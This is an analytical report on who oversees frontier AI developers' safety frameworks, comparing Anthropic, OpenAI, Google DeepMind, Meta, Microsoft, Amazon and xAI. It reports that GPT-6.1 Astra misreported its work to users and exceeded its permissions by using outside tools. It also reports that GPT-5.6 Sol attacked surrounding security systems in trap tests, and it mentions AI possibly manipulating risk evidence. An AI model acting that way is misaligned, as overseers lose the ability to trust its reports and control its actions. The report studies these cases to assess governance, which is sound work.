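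The advisory group's role in the new reviews is uncertain. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Under version 2, the group must assess every deployment the framework covers. The looser wording might only reflect the number of new reviews, since a group of senior leaders can't examine every internal step. But if it also applied to public releases, the group would have lost its main duty. The rewritten framework should settle this.

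OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders examine some of this work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR and three other organisations will get deep access to its internal models and systems.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra was an early test of whether OpenAI would apply its highest standard. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it could release the model because the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm.

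OpenAI gave evidence for this judgement. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring would have to catch the rest. The company also built traps, modelled on the Hugging Face breach, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

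Those are large improvements, but they don't show that the remaining risk is low enough. An 8.5% failure rate could be acceptable, but only with strong filters behind it. The value of Astra's perfect record depends on how many traps OpenAI set, how varied they were and whether the model could recognize them.

The announcement attributes the judgement to "we" and doesn't mention the advisory group. Readers can't tell whether the group recommended the release, asked for conditions or had doubts that leadership overruled, even though this was the most dangerous model OpenAI had proposed to release.

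An officer checking procedure would have had reason to ask whether OpenAI followed its own rule in the weeks before the announcement. OpenAI has to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and in early August it already thought that Astra might have reached that level. After the two-week pause, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had been holding back. Four days later, it announced that Astra had crossed the threshold.

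OpenAI could answer that it was still gathering evidence in August, and that it had put new safety and security requirements in place before restarting the large run. That may well satisfy the rule. But version 2 gives examples of safeguards only for the High level, so the officer would need to find out which document contained the Critical standard and when OpenAI adopted it. OpenAI also wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It had announced a rewrite by then but had apparently not finished it.

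### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed inside the company

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Jain, the head of safety systems, gave the reasons in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. The new model was better than its predecessor at finishing demanding tasks without help, but worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with work without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might have been unsafe.

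Jain described a trade-off between a lazy model, which stops to ask at every obstacle, and one that never stops and may exceed its authority. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its permissions and reporting its work accurately. This was an adequacy judgement, because staff had measured the model's behaviour and someone had decided that it wasn't good enough. Nobody reported that OpenAI had missed a test or a deadline.

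It is harder to say who made the decision. Jain explained it in public, but Reporter.gr attributes it only to "the company", and neither account describes a role for the advisory group or the board. Under version 2, Altman or his delegate had the authority to make it. Jain could have been that delegate, or could have given advice that Altman accepted.

It is also unclear whether the framework required the decision. Deception and overstepping permissions are not among its tracked categories, but they are relevant to whether the safeguards are sufficient, because one way to show that a model won't cause severe harm by itself is to show that it follows instructions and doesn't deceive people. OpenAI had said weeks earlier that a model with Astra's cyber abilities needed a very high standard of alignment. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as good at hacking, its worse behaviour might have meant that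 it failed the framework's test.

Jain's quoted explanation was about OpenAI's "bar", not the framework. If the safeguards fell short of the framework's standard, releasing the model would have broken a published commitment. But if the bar was an additional standard of the company's own, leadership could lower it for the next model without amending the framework.

The timing suggests that OpenAI scrapped the release out of sincere concern for safety, since it announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. But it still had other products to offer, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had added two GPT-6 models the week before and expected to release more soon. Altman had also endorsed a call for slower AI development earlier that month, so he may have needed little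 persuading.

Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's leadership wanted to release this model and couldn't, which is what it would take to show that an adequacy judgement binds the company. Most likely, safety staff found the model inadequate and leadership agreed. An officer who can stop a release only when the chief executive agrees can influence the decision but can't veto it. Even so, this is better than never holding a model back. In August, The Next Web proposed judging OpenAI by whether it announced its next pause itself or left somebody else to discover it, and here OpenAI confirmed the decision publicly.

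The decision also does not reveal what happened to the model inside the company. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe everywhere but has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, which suggests a lower bar for internal use. A model that ignores the limits of its permissions could also do serious damage inside the company, since employees may give it access to code and systems that no customer can reach.

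OpenAI could still change its mind. In November, it cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back models "when we need more time to meet our safety standards", which sounds more like a delay than a cancellation. If OpenAI published the model's honesty and permission scores and the scores the model needed, outsiders could check whether the company held the next model to the same standard.

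## Arrangements at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also have safety frameworks, but it is harder to find out who is in charge of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found passages on accountability in all five companies' policies, as well as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but such passages can be just a few vague sentences. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether they had a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, Microsoft scored 25% and the median was zero.

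Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have replaced their frameworks since then, and Meta now describes two officers in some detail. The others still leave a lot out, but someone may still do the work under a company's internal rules. Microsoft, for example, revised its internal Responsible AI Standard this year, according to *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026). However, outsiders can only hold a company to what it has published.

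### Google DeepMind's unnamed governance function

Of the five companies, Google DeepMind distinguishes most clearly between checking procedure and judging adequacy. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses at least once a year whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is still suited to the risks. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the results. The framework doesn't identify those bodies or the people who make the assessments.

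The framework is just as vague about who approves releases. If a model has reached one of the framework's thresholds, Google DeepMind can release it to outsiders only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. For the main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, that function must also consider a safety case. Risky internal uses, such as automating AI research, need the same approval if the model has reached a threshold for AI research or misalignment.

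The governance function can also exempt a model from the full capability assessment when the release is small, for instance to a few trusted testers, and the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. The exemption is reasonable, but anyone checking procedure would need a record of it, since there would be no assessment to check.

When judging a release, the function at Google DeepMind may consider that a competitor's model is equally capable and less well protected. OpenAI has a similar rule but, unlike Google DeepMind, must publicly acknowledge using it.

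Google has published some information about which bodies might be the governance function. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases", so this forum probably fills the role for most releases. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

An older group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, evaluates research, projects and collaborations. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists the council's co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the council reviews safety assessments and also implements safeguards. It may therefore sometimes review measures it helped put in place.

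The framework mentions none of these groups. It promises "escalation procedures" but doesn't explain where a dispute goes or who settles it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes the new version as an improvement overall but calls its governance section thin. The criticism seems fair, since an employee who thought a safety case was weak couldn't learn from the framework whom to tell.

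### Meta's two officers

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, assigns the work to a Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer oversees all testing and safeguards, supervises the Director and must provide enough staff, money and computing power for the job. The Director carries out the risk assessments, writes the public reports on each model and keeps the framework up to date.

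Both officers judge adequacy. They decide how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, which determines what protection it needs. After staff add the safeguards and assess the remaining risk, one of the officers can ask for more tests, demand stronger safeguards or approve the release.

It is unclear whether the Director can approve a release alone. One passage gives the decision to the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Under the first reading, a product team refused by one officer could try the other. Under the second, the Director could object but couldn't stop a release the Chief AI Officer wanted. Meta could fix this by changing a few words.

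Neither officer's name appears in the framework. The Chief AI Officer is probably Alexandr Wang. Meta recruited him for its superintelligence team when it invested in his company, Scale (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*), so the person with the final say on safety was probably hired to build the models.

Other people check procedure. In a mandatory review before each launch, they verify that the safeguards are in place, and an internal governance function periodically examines how the company manages risk. Meta's board oversees compliance.

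Some of Meta's rules are exact enough to apply without an officer's judgment. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it High and won't deploy it in that form until it has completed harder tests. A team in a hurry can't get around this rule by arguing, but someone still has to interpret the harder tests.

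A precise threshold can also be undemanding. One of Meta's example criteria for biology requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical attacks to get around its restrictions. A model could therefore answer unsafely 60% of the time under these attacks and still pass. Meta says it may require higher percentages for more dangerous models and has other criteria, so passing this test wouldn't be enough for a release. Still, somebody has to judge whether 40% is adequate for a particular model.

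Meta is also developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework anonymously. All reports will go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, which could discourage employees from complaining about either officer. Anthropic avoids the problem by letting employees take complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to the board.

### Executives at Microsoft and Amazon

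Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the "Executive Officers" responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on whether to deploy a model. They receive the test results and a recommendation to deploy, which must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the model can be deployed securely.

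The executives also have to assess whether staff made a "good faith attempt" to find out what the model can do and reduce its risks. This is a useful check on staff who might avoid a test for fear of the result. But staff can sincerely believe in a test that is too easy, so the executives still need to judge the evidence itself.

Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, a title similar to that of Anthropic's officer. The framework gives this person only one duty, to review changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them. Microsoft doesn't say whether the officer is also one of the executives who approve releases.

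Microsoft relies on independent internal audit, with board oversight, to check procedure. It screens its most advanced models for early signs of danger at several points in training, before deployment, and at least every six months, so the auditors would have plenty to examine. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, but its framework doesn't identify who makes that judgment.

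Amazon specifies more of the roles involved. If a model crosses a threshold, the team that tested it reports to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership must review and approve the planned safeguards, and how staff will verify that they work, before deployment. It also considers the results of the safeguard tests when deciding whether to launch.

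Sending the report to three people makes it harder for the executive who built the model to hide bad results. But Amazon only has to send it when the tests detect a problem. If testers used a weak method and wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold, no report would be required. Amazon reviews all test results in its ordinary launch process, so a reviewer might catch the mistake, but the company doesn't specify who the reviewers are.

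Neither company explains what happens when safety staff and product leaders disagree. Microsoft's executives make the final decision, so they would presumably settle the matter. At Amazon, "senior leadership" could include the head of the team that wants to launch.

### xAI's risk owners

xAI (2026) assigns "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for serious incidents. The framework doesn't name them or list which risks each one owns. This could make it clear inside the company who should have fixed a faulty filter. But a risk owner manages a danger, whereas an overseer checks how well someone else has managed it. Nothing in xAI's description gives risk owners the power to stop a release.

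xAI does make release conditional on a judgement of adequacy. It must evaluate a model before wide deployment and can proceed only if it determines that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. The rules for accepting risk don't identify whose judgement this is.

They also contain no numbers. In August 2025, xAI (2025) had said that its framework outlined quantitative thresholds that it might use. An overall judgement can take more evidence into account than a threshold can, but it matters more who makes it.

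### Grok 4 without a system card

xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 shows how little outsiders may learn about an overseer's work. Nolan (2025) reported that the company had launched the model without a system card. xAI claimed to have evaluated Grok 4 internally but gave no details.

The public could not tell whether someone at xAI had read those evaluations carefully and found the risk acceptable, someone had objected and lost the argument, or nobody had reviewed them. There was no visible sign that anyone at xAI was responsible for making sure the company published a system card, or had explained why it didn't.

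xAI's current framework commits it to documenting its risk assessments. An internal officer could check that this documentation exists, but outsiders could do so only if xAI published it. In July 2026, xAI received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The index covers much more than oversight, so these results don't show that Meta's officers do their jobs better.

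Meta promises a report for every major release and makes the Director responsible for producing it, so it would be clear whom to ask if one were missing. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the report on its Muse Spark model on the same day as the new framework. At Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Amazon, it would be difficult to tell from the framework who was at fault for a missing report.

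### Committees and single officers

A committee can include a biologist, a security engineer and a lawyer, none of whom could judge all the evidence alone. It can also keep working when someone leaves, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group did while the company apparently had no Head of Preparedness.

How much the extra reviewers help depends on how many of them must notice a problem before the committee will stop a release. Suppose a safety report contains a serious flaw, and each of five reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of them notices it is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), compared with 30% for an officer working alone. But if at least three must notice it before the committee will act, the chance falls to about 16%, which is worse than the single officer's.

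Real reviewers talk to each other, so one who finds a flaw may persuade the rest. They may also all rely on the same summary and miss the same things. If any member could stop a release, and each of the five independently and wrongly objected to 5% of good releases, the committee would hold up about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵). The voting rule therefore matters, but Google DeepMind's framework doesn't give one for its governance function.

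The main weakness of a committee is that no individual has to answer for its decision. The biologist and the security engineer can each say that the other seemed satisfied. A named officer who signs a release can't shift responsibility this way, and so should have more reason to read the evidence closely. But if that officer is overworked or lacks the expertise, there may be nobody else to notice.

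A company can have a group study the evidence and a named person make the decision. Meta comes closest of the five, since a team from several disciplines reviews the remaining risk when needed and one of its officers decides. Meta also promises that its report on each model will describe the internal process that recommended the release. Publishing any objections the reviewers raised would be more useful, because readers could then see what the officer had chosen to accept.

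A second committee can help if it examines something different from the first. Microsoft (2023) described a safety board that it ran jointly with OpenAI, and its own later review of the model inside a finished product. The later review could catch problems that only appear once a model has tools and users. But each group may assume the other has done the difficult part.

### The seven developers compared

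In this table, "not stated" means that the published framework doesn't mention such an arrangement. The company may still have one. For xAI, "not stated" refers to the rules on accepting risk and handling incidents.

| Developer | Who confirms that evaluations were done? | Who judges the safeguards? | Who may approve or stop a release? | To whom do they report? | What happens if they disagree with product leadership? |
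|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Responsible Scaling Officer oversees implementation; internal and third-party reviews check procedure | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Officer's manager not stated; risk decisions go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not stated |
| **OpenAI** | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Group advises leadership, which appoints its members | Leadership can overrule the group; the board can overrule leadership |
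| **Google DeepMind** | Yearly review of adherence; reviewers not named | An unnamed "governance function" | The same function; Google says a Launch Review forum approves releases | Not stated | "Escalation procedures", not described |
| **Meta** | Launch review and internal governance function | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Chief AI Officer; one passage also lets the Director approve | Director reports to the Chief AI Officer, whose own manager is not stated | No explicit rule; the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director |
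| **Microsoft** | Internal audit; executives check for good faith | Executive Officers or their delegates | Executive Officers or their delegates | Board has oversight; direct reporting line not stated | No explicit rule; the executives' decision is final |
| **Amazon** | Launch process; reviewers not named | Senior leadership | Senior leadership | Testers report crossed thresholds to the model team's senior vice president, the chief security officer and legal counsel | Not stated |
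| **xAI** | Not stated | The company; no person or body named | The company; no person or body named | Not stated | Not stated |

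## Independence from product leadership, and staffing

An officer with the power to stop a release may still have strong reasons not to use it. The officer's manager may want the launch, and the officer may own shares that would fall if it slipped. "Independence" is a vague word for what protects an officer from such pressures, but outsiders could check six parts of it:

1. Reporting line: who manages the officer and reviews the officer's work?
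2. Appointment and dismissal: who can give the job to somebody else, and does anyone have to agree?
3. Pay and equity: how much does the officer gain if the product succeeds?
4. Other duties: does the officer also build or sell the models?
5. Access to the board: can the officer speak to directors without the chief executive in the room?
6. Budget: can the officer hire people and rerun a test without asking the team that ran it?

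An officer can do well on some of these and badly on others.

### A founder as officer

Anthropic has given the job of Responsible Scaling Officer to people who also build its models. Jared Kaplan, as chief science officer, guided its research agenda and helped oversee development of its foundational models, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Sam McCandlish was chief technology officer until Rahul Patil took over in October 2025, and was chief architect by November.

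These duties can conflict. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Kaplan defended the change by pointing to competitors, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. He was probably also the officer who would have had to enforce a pause. His argument may be right, but a chief science officer who cared only about keeping research on schedule could have made it too, so outsiders can't tell which of his jobs shaped his view.

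As chief architect, McCandlish reported directly to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether he has a different manager for his work as Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires that a report about the officer's conduct reach at least one board member. Daniela Amodei is on the board, so that member could be the officer's own manager. Anthropic could fix this by sending such reports to its lead independent director, Reed Hastings.

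Anthropic is much stricter about the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. They must not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship, such as a family tie, with anyone who works there. The officer could hardly meet that standard. Neither could Holden Karnofsky, who was working on the policy in early 2025 and reporting to Kaplan, and who is married to Daniela Amodei (Fortune, 2025). No employee could be as detached as an outside reviewer, but Anthropic evidently accepts that shares and family ties can distort a judgement about risk.

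The officer's pay is unknown. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives figures from the prospectus for the chief executive, the president and the chief financial officer, but not for Kaplan or McCandlish. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge reduces their personal stake but may still leave a large one.

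Suppose an officer owned 0.5% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, which was Anthropic's expected valuation in October 2026. That stake would be worth $7.5 billion, or $1.5 billion after the officer gave 80% to charity. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 2%, the officer would lose $30 million. The charities would lose another $120 million, which might matter more to a generous officer. But someone that rich may not care much about losing $30 million, and a catastrophe could hurt the officer far more than a delay would.

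An officer who is also a founder has unusual security. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and decide by majority how to use it, so the officer has one of seven votes in that decision, while a hired compliance officer would have none. But the policy doesn't rule out the chief executive removing the officer after a disagreement, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could not dismiss the chief executive in response. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can elect and remove most of the directors but has no direct power over the chief executive's job.

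The officer and the chief executive jointly send decisions on Risk Reports to the board. It is not known whether the officer also meets directors alone. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Narasimhan should be used to having to prove that a product is safe before selling it. But neither man is an AI researcher, so both would benefit from hearing the officer's doubts directly.

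The officer's budget is also hard to assess. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify one, and its prospectus doesn't give a figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, but that figure doesn't show how much was available for checking the company's own claims.

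Computing power and specialists are likely to be more immediate constraints than cash. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, thezvi reports, although it has promised far more than that to computing suppliers. A chief science officer may find it easier than a compliance officer to get computing power and specialists, which is an advantage of combining the jobs.

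### OpenAI's safety leaders

OpenAI's safety leaders have less responsibility for building products than Anthropic's founders, but they seem easier to replace. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear who manages head of safety Saachi Jain, whether the board must approve her dismissal, and whether she can meet the board's safety committee without the chief executive.

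OpenAI offered its Head of Preparedness equity as well as a salary. The salary alone would give the holder little reason to favour a particular launch, but the equity might give them one, depending on its size and terms, which OpenAI didn't disclose in the reported listing. Rogelberg (2025) writes in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* that OpenAI had moved an earlier head, Aleksander Madry, to a job related to AI reasoning. Nothing suggests it did this because he objected to a release. But if management can reassign a safety leader without giving reasons, outsiders will find it hard to tell an ordinary move from a punishment.

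### Why commercial duties matter

People responsible for a product's success have reason to read evidence about the product generously, even if they are honest. When the evidence is precise, colleagues can catch this bias. If a filter fails 30% of the time and the limit is 5%, nobody can plausibly call the result a pass. But evidence about dangerous AI is often uncertain enough to support several reasonable conclusions, and a biased choice among them will look like ordinary judgement. The company can't count on detecting the bias afterwards, so it has to prevent it by giving the decision to someone without commercial duties.

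Suppose a company will release a model only if the chance of severe harm is below 2%, and the evidence supports any estimate from 1% to 3%. An officer who always settles on 1.5% will approve every such model and be able to defend each decision, so only the pattern of approvals might look suspicious. If an unbiased officer would approve half of these borderline models, five approvals in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But with two borderline releases a year, five approvals would take two and a half years, and nobody knows whether an unbiased officer would approve half.

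The last step in this argument is the weakest. Taking away an officer's commercial duties removes one source of bias, but the officer may still own shares and may become biased towards refusing. An officer who will be blamed for a disaster, but get no credit for a useful product, has a reason to be too cautious. Too much caution is probably the better error when the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. For a smaller risk, it could keep a valuable model from people who need it without making anyone much safer.

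### The case for a senior insider

Defenders of Anthropic's arrangement could say a founder knows things an independent officer would miss. Someone who helped train a model may know which tests it could have learned to pass and which engineer has doubts about the results. A founder can also call the chief executive the night before a launch and expect to be taken seriously.

Some evidence suggests that senior insiders will accept commercial losses for safety. In reply to a critic, Dario Amodei listed choices that had lost Anthropic money or advantage, including delaying Mythos and filtering biology requests very aggressively. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that such choices required substantial sacrifice, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

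Standing helps an officer stop a launch once they have decided to, but it doesn't remove the conflict or make them more willing to decide that. A list of delayed models also doesn't show how many others an independent judge would have delayed. And a founder's standing may make other people less willing to object, since a junior researcher could hesitate to tell a founder that the founder's model is unsafe.

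The objection does show that independence isn't enough. An officer with no commercial duties, no technical knowledge and no influence would be easy to ignore. But a company can supply some of what that officer lacks, for example by providing expert staff and letting only the board dismiss the officer. It is much harder to give a founder a neutral view of the company he helped create.

### Evidence from banks

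Banks offer some of the best evidence on whom a risk officer should report to, because their reporting lines differed when the 2007–08 crisis hit. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined whether banks in a sample of 372 from the US did better if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive or someone else. They measured performance by return on equity and by the return from holding the bank's stock throughout the crisis.

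Banks whose risk officers reported to the board did significantly better on both measures, though in that period doing better often meant losing less. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly had either no significant relationship with performance or a negative one. So an independent board may be of limited use if the person who knows about the risks reports to it only through the chief executive.

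In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength of the whole risk function at more than 70 large US bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its best-paid people and was paid a lot relative to the chief executive. The index also included the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

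Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk during it. Tail risk here meant the average loss on a bank's shares over its worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

This index gives some support to the defenders of senior insiders, because it treats high rank and pay as signs of strength. But the bank's risk officer was senior within risk management and usually didn't run lending. Together, the two studies suggest that the officer should have the rank of a founder and report to the board, but not run the business that creates the risk.

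Neither study proves that changing the organisation chart would make a bank safer, because nobody assigned risk officers to banks at random. A cautious board might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, so the officer could be a sign of the caution rather than its cause. Comparing each bank with itself over time would rule out lasting differences between banks as an explanation, but not a change in attitude that led a board to do both at once.

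Banks also differ from AI developers in whom their mistakes harm. A bank's bad loans hurt its shareholders, so an officer who prevents them protects the bank's profits as well as the public. An AI developer could make money from a model that exposes outsiders to a catastrophic risk. Its officer may therefore face a stronger conflict between profit and public safety than a bank's officer does, and share prices would be a poor measure of how well the officer resolved it.

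### Protections for data protection officers

The EU has written several of these parts of independence into law for a different job. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, and Article 38 protects that officer's position. The officer must:

- report directly to the highest level of management
- take part, properly and in good time, in all issues concerning personal data
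- receive the resources, access to data and training that the job requires
- be free of instructions on how to carry out the job, and of dismissal or penalties for doing it.

A data protection officer can have other duties, but the employer must make sure they don't create a conflict of interest. In the X-FAB Dresden case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a conflict can exist if those duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. In 2020, Belgium's data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit.

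A similar rule for AI would probably disqualify both of Anthropic's officers, who have helped decide what models to build and how to train them. Anthropic has published no equivalent protection against dismissal. It promises employees who report breaches protection from retaliation, but makes no such promise to an officer who refuses a release.

Copying all of Article 38 would be a mistake, however, because the two officers have different powers. Under Article 39, a data protection officer monitors compliance, advises the organisation and cooperates with the regulator. This is mostly verification, and the organisation still makes the decisions. Anthropic's officer approves releases. If nobody could instruct or dismiss that person, a company could not correct an officer with poor judgement. Requiring the board's consent to a dismissal would protect the officer while still allowing the company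 to remove them.

The GDPR's rule on timing would transfer more easily. An officer who hears about a model before training can ask for a different test while the change is still easy to make, whereas one who first hears about it a week before launch can do little except approve it or cause an expensive delay.

### People, access and time

Verifying a test and judging its adequacy require different staff. To verify that a test took place, someone needs permission to open the training logs and test settings, and enough technical knowledge to read them. To judge whether the test was good enough, the officer needs specialists in the field being tested who could have designed the test and can rerun it in a better way.

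Anthropic's August Risk Report illustrates the range of expertise needed. Its chapter on misalignment runs for more than 60 pages and covers subjects from hidden abilities and training methods to sandboxing (confining a model to a sealed environment). The report also assesses chemical and biological weapons. An officer reading alone could follow the arguments but would struggle to spot mistakes across all these subjects.

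Companies disclose little about the staff who could help these officers. When Anthropic appointed Kaplan in October 2024, it was also hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the teams that carry out the policy, but it hasn't published the size of the officer's own team. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, about 5,300 people worked at the company by September 2026, so the minimum of 200 who receive the full Risk Report is just under 4% of the staff. Anthropic doesn't say how many can open the records behind the report. Rogelberg reports that OpenAI has disclosed that its council on users' wellbeing has eight members, but the company doesn't appear to have published the size of its Safety Advisory Group.

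How much time officers have for review is equally unclear. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report, but it sets no minimum period for the officer. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, OpenAI's testers had much less time for some models in 2025 than the six months they had for GPT-4, and some of those working on the later model o3 had less than a week. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient. That could well explain part of the difference, but people may still need as long as before to interpret an ambiguous result.

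### A two-week review

A review can quickly run out of time. Suppose four reviewers have ten working days to examine a model that has gone through 30 evaluations. If each reviewer does six hours of concentrated work a day, they have 240 hours in total.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Confirm that all 30 evaluations followed the rules, at 2 hours each | 60 |
| Read the reports, hold meetings and write a recommendation | 40 |
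| Time left to challenge evaluations | 140 |

Challenging an evaluation means reading transcripts, rerunning part of the test with better methods and working out what the results mean. If each challenge takes 35 hours, the team can challenge four of the 30 evaluations. If three of the 30 have a serious flaw and the team picks four at random, it has only about a 36% chance of picking at least one flawed evaluation. Experienced reviewers would choose better, because they would start with the tests that the case for release depends on most.

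Challenging all 30 would take 1,150 hours. The company would need 20 reviewers instead of four, or the same four people could take 48 working days, almost ten weeks.

Given these numbers, an officer's job could also change without anyone deciding to change it. The team can finish the procedural checks in a quarter of its time and report that it has covered every evaluation, but it can't make a similar claim about adequacy. A busy officer may therefore spend more and more of the review on the procedural checks, because they can be finished, until approving a release means little more than confirming that the tests took place.

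Automation could reduce the number of staff an officer needs. Anthropic built a system to attack its own biological weapons filters, and an officer with a similar system could test a filter without hiring hundreds of testers. Other AI systems could read transcripts and flag the strange ones.

But the officer would then need to know whether those systems had missed anything, and the systems might share the weaknesses of the model under review. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence once it does much of the research behind their risk assessments. Somebody would have to check a sample of the AI's work by hand, preferably including transcripts it had labeled harmless.

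Extra reviewers can't shorten every test either. A laboratory trial of whether a model helps beginners do dangerous biology may take months because participants have to learn techniques and repeat experiments. If the officer first asks for such a trial during a two-week review, the only choices are to delay the launch or decide without the results.

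## Laws, audits and outside reviews of the officer's work

An officer who is short of time, or who answers to the executive behind a launch, needs other people to catch what the officer misses. These reviewers might work for a government, an outside evaluator or the company's own audit team. Like the officer, they can check whether the company followed its framework or judge whether its safeguards are enough. So far, the law mostly supports checking whether the framework was followed, while judging the safeguards depends largely on outsiders whom developers invite.

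### What California's SB 53 punishes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to Lawfare. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework.

The law requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights, third-party risk assessments, and the dangers of using models inside the company. Another is internal governance, meaning the practices that ensure the company carries out the rest. The law doesn't require a Responsible Scaling Officer or anyone similar, so a company could describe a committee instead.

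California also requires the developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. But the developer chooses the standard, and the state doesn't set a minimum.

The law appears to penalise a company more readily for breaking its framework than for writing a weak one. Having weak safeguards is not a violation in itself, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The same penalty applies if the developer fails to publish the required documents, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks.

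Suppose one company promises to attack its biological weapons filter 1,000 times before a release and stops after 990 attempts. Another promises ten attempts and makes all ten. Only the first company has broken its framework, although it has tested its filter far more thoroughly. The attorney general would probably ignore ten missing attempts, and the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. Still, a company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to promise only ten attempts.

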